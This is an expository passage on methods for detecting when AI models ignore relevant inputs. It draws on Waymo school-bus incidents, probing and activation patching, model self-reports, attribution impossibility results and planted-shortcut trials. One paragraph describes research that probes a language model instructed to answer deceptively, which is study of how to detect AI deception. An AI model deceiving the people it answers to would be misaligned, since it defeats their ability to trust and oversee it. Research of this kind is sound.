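Cars on public roads have failed in ways that resemble these omissions. The best-documented case involves Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped at a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while students were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the following month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

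In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved on after the software determined that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The software could already make way for such vehicles, but the problem began with an August 2025 update that changed how it predicted other road users' behavior.

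By this account, the cars used the bus's signals but another consideration overrode them. In simplified form:

| | Software judges that the way is clear for priority vehicles | Software judges that the car is blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| **Bus signals off** | drives on | drives on |
| **Bus signals on** | waits | drives on, but should wait |

A tester who compared signals on and off only in the left column would have found a perfect response. A test that ended when the car first stopped, or an open-loop test covering only the next three seconds, would also have missed the failure. Finding it would have required running the scene until the bus switched off its signals. Running the same scenes on the software from before and after August could also have shown that the update caused the problem.

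A similar failure can have a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. To a bystander, this would have looked much like the failures of the recalled cars, but here a person had supplied the wrong information. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

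Field reports are also a poor way to judge how often a car ignores something. In a letter in NHTSA's file, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, but didn't say how often Waymo cars waited correctly. The failure rate would be 5% if the cars met 30 stopped buses a week, but 0.5% if they met 300. NHTSA knew that the cars drove about two million miles a week, but that doesn't show how many stopped buses they met.

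Judging a repair from such reports is just as hard. The school district complained that five of the passes came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said updates were in place. But according to the recall report, Waymo installed the main fix gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

Later evidence is more worrying. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Both statements can be true, because the period since March includes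 the summer holidays and a car gets a citation only if someone records the incident and the authorities act on it.

Waymo also recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This looks like PlanT 2.0's failure to react to a construction sign, but the cause may be different. The cars may have missed the signs, misread them or given them too little weight. Investigators could replay the recorded approach with and without the closure sign, keeping any cones and barriers the same. If the car planned to enter the ramp both times, the sign made no difference to its decision. Investigators would then need the car's internal records to find out whether it had detected the sign.

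## Evidence from inside the model and from its own reports

If an edit should change the output but doesn't, testers who can record the model's internal activity can look for the point where the edited information stops having an effect. Otherwise, they may still be able to ask the model what its answer depends on.

### Probes and patching

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular fact:

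1. Run the model on many inputs for which the fact is known, such as 1,000 patients with known kidney function, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the fact from a weighted sum of those activations.
3. Check the classifier on patients it hasn't seen.

Activation patching tests whether the output depends on the activations:

1. Run the model on both inputs of a counterfactual pair and save the activations.
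2. Run it on the second input again, but replace the activations at one place with those from the first.
3. Measure how much the output moves.

Suppose a tiny dosing model has two activations. h₁ is 1 when the drug is tramadol. h₂ should be 1 when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min and 0 otherwise. The model recommends a lower dose whenever its score is above zero. Three versions of this model make the same mistake at a clearance of 52, each for one of the causes described at the beginning:

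| Cause | Formula for the score | Scores at 20 and 52 | Probe for low clearance | Copying h₂ from the first run into the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not perceived (h₂ is always 0) | 3h₁ + 2h₂ | 3 and 3 | No better than guessing | No change |
| Perceived but not used | 3h₁ | 3 and 3 | Always right | No change |
| Used but overridden | h₁ + 2h₂ | 3 and 1 | Always right | Score rises from 1 to 3 |

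The tester needs both methods to tell the three apart. The tester also has to record the score, because the recommendation is the same in every run.

The middle row shows why a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses a fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, adds that a probe may detect something that usually accompanies the fact. For example, a probe for kidney function might detect the patient's age instead. A complex probe may also derive the fact on its own or fit noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the 90% is weak evidence that the model represents the fact.

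A failed linear probe isn't conclusive either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones.

What a probe can read from a model's activations can differ greatly from what affects the output. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B was right every time at all 32 layers, but changing the activations had the largest effect at layer 5.

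In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, to judge factual statements deceptively, and examined a probe that reads from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how closely they matched the probe's weights and by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe relied on and 1% for 16 random ones.

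The contrast was weaker when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The probe-only features had some influence, so the study mainly shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to how much influence a feature has.

A tester can also erase what the probe found. If w is the direction in which the probe reads the fact and h is the list of activations, the erased version is

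h̃ = h − [(h · w) / ‖w‖²] w

In the dosing model, with h = (1, 1) and w = (0, 1), erasing the component of h along w leaves (1, 0). If the output changes, the model probably used the information, although imperfect erasure can also change the output by damaging something else. If the output stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the information may be redundant. A network that can read the kidney value from either of two places will give the same answer when a tester erases one.

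### An ostrich with three legs

Zhang's probe for the Visual Insensitivity Gap only distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, trained probes to read the correct count from a model's activations.

One experiment used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed a familiar number, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, answered correctly for 138 of the original pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it repeated its original answer for the edited picture. Rewording "How many legs does this animal have?" as "Count the legs of this animal" made little difference.

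For each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts a count from 1 to 9, on ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly. They then applied the probes to the edited pictures, using only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new photographs. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3-billion-parameter model gave the familiar count, the probe for at least one intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For a 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 62.5%.

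The model seems to have represented the extra leg in roughly half of the failures. This estimate may be too high, because checking many layers gives a probe many chances to produce the right number by chance. In the remaining failures, the model may not have detected the edit.

Next, Zhou and colleagues measured whether the edit's effect on the probe predicted its effect on the model's output. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the relationship was weak in layers 12 to 23 and about seven times as strong in layers 24 to 35. The larger Qwen version and LLaVA-v1.6-7B also showed a lasting relationship only in later layers, starting between 59% and 77% of the way through the network.

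Part of this pattern follows from the method. In the photographs used to train the probes, the true count and the model's answer always matched, so a probe could have learned to read either. In the last layers, where the model forms its answer, a probe that reads the upcoming answer will predict the output well.

The patching experiment, which they ran only on the 3-billion-parameter model, avoids this problem. They ran the model on the original picture but replaced its activations at the last word of the prompt with those from the edited picture. They then measured how far the model's preference moved from the familiar count towards the edited one, in log-odds:

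| Layer where the activations were replaced | Average movement towards the edited count |
|---|---|
| 26 | 0.067 |
| 27 | 0.223 |
| 35 (last) | 0.301 |

Nearly all of the jump at layer 27 came from its attention step, which brings in information from other positions in the input. Replacing the activations at the last layer reproduces the output for the edited picture, so the edit's entire average effect on the model's preference is 0.301. If the model were evenly split between two legs and three, a shift of that size would raise the probability of three to only about 57%.

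The small effects at earlier layers don't prove that the model didn't use the information there. The researchers replaced the activations at only one position, so later layers could still read the original picture from the other positions and undo the change.

### Answers that survive every level of blur

Zhou and colleagues also tested the three models on twelve benchmarks, blurring each picture in seven steps until even the outlines of objects had disappeared. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. On average, 32.2% of answers were unchanged for the smaller Qwen model, 28.7% for the larger one and 48.1% for LLaVA. Comparing only the clearest and blurriest pictures would have given higher figures of 49.2%, 45.2% and 57.6%, because some answers changed and later changed back.

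In one case, the larger Qwen model was asked what some cows were eating and answered "hay" at every level of blur, though the right answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what was in the picture to the general association between cows and hay.

But many surviving answers were correct. On RePOPE, a relabelled version of the POPE questions about whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. About half of the answers survived, and more than 93% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark rewards answers that don't respond to the lost detail.

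But a model that used the pictures perfectly could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose it answers correctly when the picture is clear and says "no" when it can't see the object. If half of the objects are absent, every "no" survives and every "yes" eventually changes to "no". Overall accuracy then falls from 100% to 50%, and the half of the answers that survive are all correct. Reporting survival separately for "yes" and "no" answers would help distinguish this model from one that ignores the picture.

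### Direction words and absent objects

Internal measurements can also show which parts of an instruction affect a robot's movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate actions. They used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks and changed the instructions by replacing words with synonyms, using more general terms such as "fruit" for "apple", reversing directions such as "left", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or leaving the instruction blank.

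For each change, they copied activations, one layer at a time, from the run with the normal instruction into the run with the altered instruction. They then measured how much closer this brought the predicted movement to the recorded movement.

Reversing a direction in the instruction had the largest effects in the early layers of both GR00T and π0.5. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, about the same as using a synonym in GR00T and less than changing the verb in π0.5. A blank instruction had a strong effect, especially in GR00T's later layers.

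A direction word can determine where the robot's arm should go. Changing "the left plate" to "the right plate" may also name another possible target, so this edit is the closest of these to a valid new instruction. When the instruction names an absent object, the robot has nothing to move towards, and the scene and the rest of the sentence may be enough to identify a task it has practised.

Results from Jiang and colleagues fit this explanation. Replacing the object names with random nouns lowered GR00T's success rate only from 98.5% to 94.4% in LIBERO's Object scenes, but from 97.5% to 75.2% in the Goal scenes, where the layout doesn't reveal the task.

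The comparison between direction words and absent objects isn't entirely fair, though. Wulff and Cangelosi could reverse directions only in instructions that contained them, and those tasks may depend more on language than the others. They also compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a robot that obeys it should move away from that demonstration, so a large effect shows that the word influenced the movement, but not that the robot understood it.

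The choice of measurement also mattered. In GR00T, reversing the direction word greatly changed the predicted movement but barely changed the overall pattern of activations, so a tester who looked only for large internal changes would have missed one of the most influential words.

To save time, Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effect of patching from gradients, which show how the output responds to very small changes. For GR00T, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual patching. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09, and the estimates for reversed directions often had the wrong sign. Actual patching in selected layers still showed that direction words had a strong effect in π0.5. In some late layers, the measured effects were the opposite of those expected, possibly because later parts of the network partly compensate for disturbed activity, as backup heads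 do in GPT-2 small.

Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to identify the newly named object, and the probes were almost always right. But the probes used activations at the instruction's words, so they may have done little more than detect the new word. Their success shows that the word wasn't completely lost, but not that the part of the model that chooses the movement received the information in a usable form.

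Jiang and colleagues also found that π0.5's activations for different instructions grouped mainly by target object before fine-tuning, but that the middle layers grouped them mainly by scene afterward. This change may help explain the failures, since it fits a policy that has learned to infer the task from the layout, although they don't claim that it caused them.

### Predicting where other cars will go

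A driving model can also fail to use information about another car soon enough. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that imitates recorded drivers, one that learned by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, which predicts the paths of several vehicles. They trained linear probes to read where other cars would be one to four seconds later, on a grid with cells 12.5 metres wide.

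With more training data, the models got better at ignoring distant cars, but their activations barely distinguished nearby cars that were approaching from those that weren't. In the imitation model's collisions, the probe's signal concentrated near the model's own car only in the last second. The trial-and-error model showed a similar pattern, but it had far fewer collisions to analyse.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models represented the dangerous car too late to avoid it. Some of the late rise in the signal for that car is unavoidable, because the car is close only just before the crash. The analysis also leaves out near misses. If the same signal appeared earlier when a model avoided a crash, the conclusion would be much stronger.

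They then tested whether wrong predictions about other cars lead to bad plans. They changed the activations for one car so that the probe read a different future position, and used a second probe to read the model's own plan. In some cases, they moved the other car's predicted position into the model's path to see whether the plan avoided it. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for SMART.

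This is better evidence than a probe alone that the network uses the information, because the researchers changed the network's activations and saw the plans change. But only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake, and the cars never drove the new plans. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions would show how easily the plans change in general.

Removing all the other cars from the simulation made the models drive worse, although an empty road should be easier. They left the road more often and made less progress towards their goal. The effect was smaller for models trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the models had come to depend on traffic, because most training scenes contained several vehicles.

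This resembles the missingness bias in image classifiers, and it can mislead an omission test. If a tester removes a car and the plan changes, the model may be reacting to the unusually empty road rather than to the car's position or speed. Moving the car to a harmless place would be a better control than deleting it.

### Asking the model what it needs

All of these methods require access to the model's internal activity, and none of the models studied had more than about 9 billion parameters. Outsiders rarely have such access to the leading commercial models, so reliable self-reports from those models would be valuable.

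Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether vision-language models can predict how a missing input would affect their answers. For example, they might give a model a film's plot without its poster and ask for the film's genres, the genres it would give if it also had the poster, and whether the plot was sufficient. They then supplied both the plot and the poster and compared the new answer with the prediction.

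The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks. These were the film task, two mathematical tasks in which the text and the picture contained the same information, and driving questions for which the researchers withheld three of six camera views. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed.

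The first two columns below give medians for all ten models. The last two come from a check on the eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual change, same prompt format | Change from the prompt format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Even or odd functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
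| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% | 26.2% | 19.0% |

The last column matters because the researchers used a long prompt for the predictions and a short one for the answers with both inputs. Using the short prompt throughout made little difference to the gap. But switching between the two prompts, with the same inputs, changed the genres the model gave for films almost as often as adding the missing plot or poster did. An answer counted as changed even if the model added or dropped only one genre.

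The models therefore predicted their own behaviour badly. But the film results are weak evidence that they underestimated the value of the missing input, because adding an irrelevant picture might also have changed many answers. The maximum-flow results are somewhat more convincing, because restoring the input changed clearly more answers than the prompt format did.

The prompt's wording also affected the predictions. The standard prompt told models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, which may have encouraged them to predict no change. Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings on two models. Removing that instruction raised the predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the actual 68.8%. Across all tasks and alternative wordings, actual change was higher than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, equal in 8 and lower in 4.

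The models' warnings were of limited use. On films, they had called the available input insufficient in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer later changed. The answer changed in 77.6% of the cases with this warning, compared with 70.1% of all cases, so the warning was a weak predictor of a change. Nearly all the tests ran with the models' reasoning mode switched off. Switching it on for two small Gemma models left the gap almost unchanged, but the larger models might respond differently.

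Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what answer each input would have supported alone. On films, the models' reports implied that they had needed both inputs in 14.3% of cases. When the researchers tested each input separately, in 38.0% of cases neither one produced the answer the models had given with both.

On the driving questions, when a model's report pointed to just one set of cameras, that set contained the relevant evidence 97.3% of the time. Testing which set alone reproduced the model's answer identified the right set less often, in 86.9% of such cases. A model's report can therefore identify the relevant camera even when its answer doesn't depend on that camera.

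## Testing the detection methods where the right answer is known

A test for missing sensitivity can give wrong results, but its errors are hard to identify on an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain which factors the model uses. Researchers can instead build models that are known to use or ignore a factor, run the test on them and count its errors.

Suppose a tester builds 100 dosing models, 20 of which ignore kidney function. Ten of the other 80 can also infer it from elsewhere in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis of kidney disease. When an edit gives a model no reason to change its answer, the answer still changes by chance 20% of the time. The tester edits the creatinine clearance once and reports an omission if the answer stays the same. The test catches 16 of the 20 models that ignore kidney function and misses the four whose answers changed by chance. It also wrongly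 flags eight of the ten models that can infer kidney function from elsewhere in the record.

*Recall* is the share of real omissions that the test reports. *Precision* is the share of reported omissions that are real.

| Test | Real omissions reported | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the clearance only | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 67% |
| Edit the clearance and the diagnosis | 16 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 100% |
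| Report an omission every time | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 20% |

Precision also depends on how common omissions are. If only 2% of models ignored kidney function, the first test would correctly flag 16 of every 1,000 models and wrongly flag 98, a precision of 14%.

Most published trials count how often a method finds the features a model uses. Misses and false alarms swap when a tester is looking for features the model ignores. A method that overlooks a feature the model uses gives the tester a false alarm, and one that highlights a feature the model ignores causes the tester to miss an omission.

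### What attribution scores cannot reveal

An attribution method scores each input feature for its contribution to the output. For a large class of these methods, a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, and cite a study of clinical trials that took a zero score to mean the model ignored the feature.

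The proof covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for a set of baseline inputs. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

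Four example models set a dose in milligrams from creatinine clearance alone, and the dose changes linearly between the values shown. The patient has a clearance of 35, and the baseline patient has a clearance of 90. Because clearance is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the dose at 35 minus the dose at 90.

| Model | Dose at 25 | Dose at 35 | Dose at 45 | Dose at 90 | Score | Dose changes between 25 and 45? |
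|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | No |
| B | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 | −20 | No |
| D | 50 | 100 | 100 | 120 | −20 | Yes |

Models A and B both score zero, but B halves the dose if the patient's clearance falls by 10. Models C and D both score −20, although C gives the same dose throughout the range around the patient's clearance. The score depends on the dose each model gives at a clearance of 90, which is irrelevant to the tester's question.

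The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of interest. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. For any rule that uses only the attribution scores to decide whether a model responds to the feature, it then follows that

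specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here has its statistical meaning, the chance of detecting a response, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Each is the worst case over all possible models. A rule that detects every kind of response at least 90% of the time must therefore raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time on some model that doesn't respond, which is no better than random guessing.

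The theorem is a worst-case result, so the scores may still work on the networks people actually train. Linear models are an exception to it, and a simple gradient reliably answers questions about small enough changes. To test trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of numbers, but no method did much better than guessing on pictures.

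These experiments don't show how well the scores identify features that a model ignores completely. A feature counted as influential only if changing it moved the output more than in 80% of comparison cases, so the "insensitive" features could still have some influence.

Querying the model directly does work. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. If the feature can change the output by at least ε within a distance δ, then n random queries will detect this with probability

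1 − [1 − 2ε / (Lδ)]ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The cost rises exponentially when several features vary together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

### Planted shortcuts in pictures and text

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution methods identify what a trained network uses, by training networks that needed a known cue to classify accurately. They randomly assigned labels to photographs of similar bird species, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered every picture in one class, for example by blurring part of it or adding a watermark. A network that looked only at the birds would be right half the time, so one with over 95% accuracy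 had to be using the alteration. About 70 of their 100 networks passed that threshold.

Nearly all of the attribution should then have fallen on the altered area. SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69% there, but the area covered an average of 40% of the picture. A watermark identified one class and its absence identified the other, and the methods were often better at showing that a network had used the watermark's presence than its absence.

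A similar test changed every "a", "an" and "the" in beer reviews to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The network reached over 97% accuracy. Its attention weights set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, and the articles received 8.6% of the total weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. A tester who assumed that the network ignores words with low attention would have wrongly concluded that it ignored the articles, which were the only words that mattered.

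In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained networks on more complicated rules, seven in all. Their pictures contained a letter, a large box and a small box in various combinations. The researchers confirmed that each network followed its rule by using pictures that differed in a single object. Under one rule, the answer was 1 only if both boxes were present, and the letter made no difference.

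For rules that involved one object, most methods placed more than half of the attribution on the right object on average. For the five more complex rules, only one method did so on every type of picture, and only for one rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule, so a tester couldn't tell from its highlights that a network ignored the letter.

A network trained on planted cues may not learn all of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. Anyone who assumed that it used both would have marked a correct attribution as wrong.

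Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. It counts the pixels of several chosen colours and names the most common one. To recognise a colour, it checks the red, green and blue values separately and calculates

max(0, m_R + m_G + m_B − 2)

where each m is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if all three values match, so the network ignores every other colour exactly. Disconnecting the detector for one of the colours it is supposed to count would plant an omission with a known answer.

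The network also has a second mode in which unfamiliar colours produce unpredictable outputs, much as black squares do in trained image classifiers. The usual way to check an attribution is to alter the highlighted pixels and see how the output changes. This check became unreliable in the second mode.

### Designed experiments with several factors

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, plants two kinds of fault and looks for them by varying several factors of a scene in a planned way. Analysis of variance then groups the pictures by one factor at a time and calculates

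F = variation in the model's error between groups / variation within groups

An F near 1 means that the factor makes no more difference than chance would.

In the first experiment, a network had to name simple shapes. Its training pictures contained a shortcut, because a shape's horizontal position revealed its name, and a gap in coverage, because only a few of 40 orientations appeared.

| Factor | Planted fault | F before repair | F after repair |
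|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | None; this is the answer | 219.7 | 8.3 |
| Orientation | Gap in coverage | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Scale | None | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Horizontal position | Shortcut | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Vertical position | None | 1.5 | 1.5 |

To tell the two faults apart, Sarkar first checks whether the model does much worse on values that were rare or missing in training. If it does, the fault is a gap in coverage; otherwise, a statistically significant F for an irrelevant factor means a shortcut. This procedure found both planted faults, but scale and vertical position were also significant and would count as shortcuts under the same rule. If those two are false alarms, recall is 100% and precision is 50% on this very small test. The dependence on scale may be real, though, since small shapes are harder to recognise.

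The repair added training pictures and penalized the network for reacting internally to an irrelevant factor. It removed the horizontal shortcut, but the F for scale rose from 5.8 to 26.3. In a second experiment, where a network outlined objects in artificial scenes, the F for background complexity fell from 89.8 to 9.8, but the F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar calls this *sensitivity transfer*. The size of the increase for camera angle may be misleading, because F is a ratio and the repaired network scored 0.998 out of 1. With so little error left, even a tiny difference between camera angles can produce a large F. Still, the extra pictures worked better without the penalty in both experiments.

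Neither planted fault is an omission, and analysing the network's errors, as this test does, would be a poor way to find one. A network that always answers "square" is wrong about every shape except squares. Its error depends strongly on shape, so shape would get a very large F even though the network ignores it. Analysing the network's answers instead would avoid this problem.

### An agent that proposes and tests its own ideas

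Both approaches so far need a person to choose the factors. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model with tools for generating and editing pictures. The language model suggests an attribute that a vision model might rely on, runs experiments and writes a conclusion. To check this, it creates new pictures with and without the suspected attribute. If the vision model's scores don't differ as predicted, the language model starts another round, up to a limit of ten.

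The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with planted dependences. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that lowers the score if some other attribute is missing. One model, for example, gives birds a lower score unless they are on a beach. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from three simpler automated methods did, and the agent's descriptions improved over the rounds.

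The agent had much more trouble with redundant attributes. In ten additional models, the score depended on two attributes. The agent found both in four of the five models that needed both at once, but in only one of the five where either was enough. Li and colleagues think it stopped looking after finding the first.

Some of these planted spurious dependences also cause missing sensitivity. For example, a bird detector that relies on a beach background reacts too weakly to birds elsewhere. When the researchers ran the agent on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, it reported that the detector relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. A tester could then add a pedestrian to a road without a crosswalk and check whether the detector's pedestrian score rises enough.

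### Attention against object removal

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested whether attention shows which objects affect a driving planner. They used object removal as the reference instead of planting a known answer. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn from the input of PlanT 2.0 and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 m/s or the planned path by more than 1.5 m. They set the limits that high because reordering the objects in the input caused larger changes about 1% of the time.

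The table gives results for the attention measure with the highest recall. Recall and precision here refer to finding objects that affect the plan.

| Scene | Recall with one relevant object | Recall with two relevant objects | Precision when attention selects one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, single lane | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
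| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The best recall and the best precision come from different settings, so no single setting achieves both. The planner's attention tended to go to the vehicle directly ahead, which explains the high recall on simple roads. In one intersection scene, its attention went to a car that was leaving and missed one crossing the planner's path.

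Low precision matters most for omission tests. Even at the more selective setting, removing the object that attention picked out made no measurable difference in about half of the intersection cases and nearly three quarters of the straight-road cases. Strong attention to a pedestrian is therefore poor evidence that the planner will respond to them.

The reference is imperfect too. Removing one object at a time misses redundant objects, like the two cars at the T-junction, so highlighting them doesn't count as correct. Attention's true precision may therefore be somewhat higher. Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, note that leaving out one database column at a time can likewise underestimate the importance of redundant columns. In their largest test, they planted 20 columns derived from the right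 answers, so removing any one leaves 19 others with overlapping information.

### Which trials plant an omission

Most of these trials are better tests of methods for finding shortcuts than of methods for finding omissions.

| Trial | What the researchers planted | Does it plant an omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A cue that alone predicts the label | Only if the bird's species still counts as the right answer |
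| Kim and colleagues | Rules about letters and boxes | Only if the network was supposed to read the letter |
| Sarkar | A shortcut and a gap in coverage | No |
| Li and colleagues | Dependence on an extra attribute | Not directly, but some models react too weakly without it |
| Upendra and colleagues | Columns that leak the answer | No |
| Lusvarghi and Gozalvez | Nothing | No |

Models that never receive the factor provide clearer test cases. Lian and colleagues trained a robot policy without instructions, so it certainly ignores them. This omission does not affect its success rate at all on LIBERO's Object tasks, but it does on the Goal tasks. Guo and colleagues hid influential objects from their artificial planners, and their Causal Response Index detected the loss. Both omissions are extreme. A model that ignores kidney function for only some patients would be a harder test, and researchers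 could create omissions of different strengths to find the weakest one a method can detect.

A system with a known dependence can also serve as a positive control. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied robots that have to remember which drawer holds an object. They first tested a simple scripted program that reads the stored record. The program's choices changed when they substituted a record naming a different drawer, but not when the new record named the same drawer or when they made the smallest numerical change a computer can represent.

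By contrast, in another task with a learned memory, the smallest possible numerical change to the memory, combined with the procedure for installing it, altered 11.9% of outcomes. Replacing a stored record with one that held a different fact had no clearly greater effect than replacing it with another record of the same fact. Without these controls, the changed outcomes could have been mistaken for evidence that the robot was using what it remembered. The results don't prove that the robot ignored the facts, because it was performing near chance and some of the substituted records never reached it.

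### Where candidate factors come from

A test that catches every planted omission still covers only the factors on its list. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models that review answer keys. In one study, the models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. The proposed explanation is that a reviewer can question only the items it can name.

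Testers can draw candidates from several sources:

| Source | Main advantage | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Often state the required change | Situations that no rule covers |
| Physical models | Can rank every detected object | Undetected objects and social conventions, such as stopping for a school bus |
| Expert lists | Include unwritten knowledge | Factors that experts overlook or disagree about |
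| Incident logs | Show combinations that caused real failures | Failures that nobody reported or that have not happened yet |
| Automated proposals | Supply many candidates cheaply | Ideas unfamiliar to the model that proposes them |

Rules are the best starting point for an omission test because they state how the output must change, which is the hardest part to establish. Incident logs complement rules by supplying cases that few people would think to test. For example, Waymo's recall report describes a vehicle encountering a stopped school bus while its software classified the vehicle as blocking a priority vehicle.

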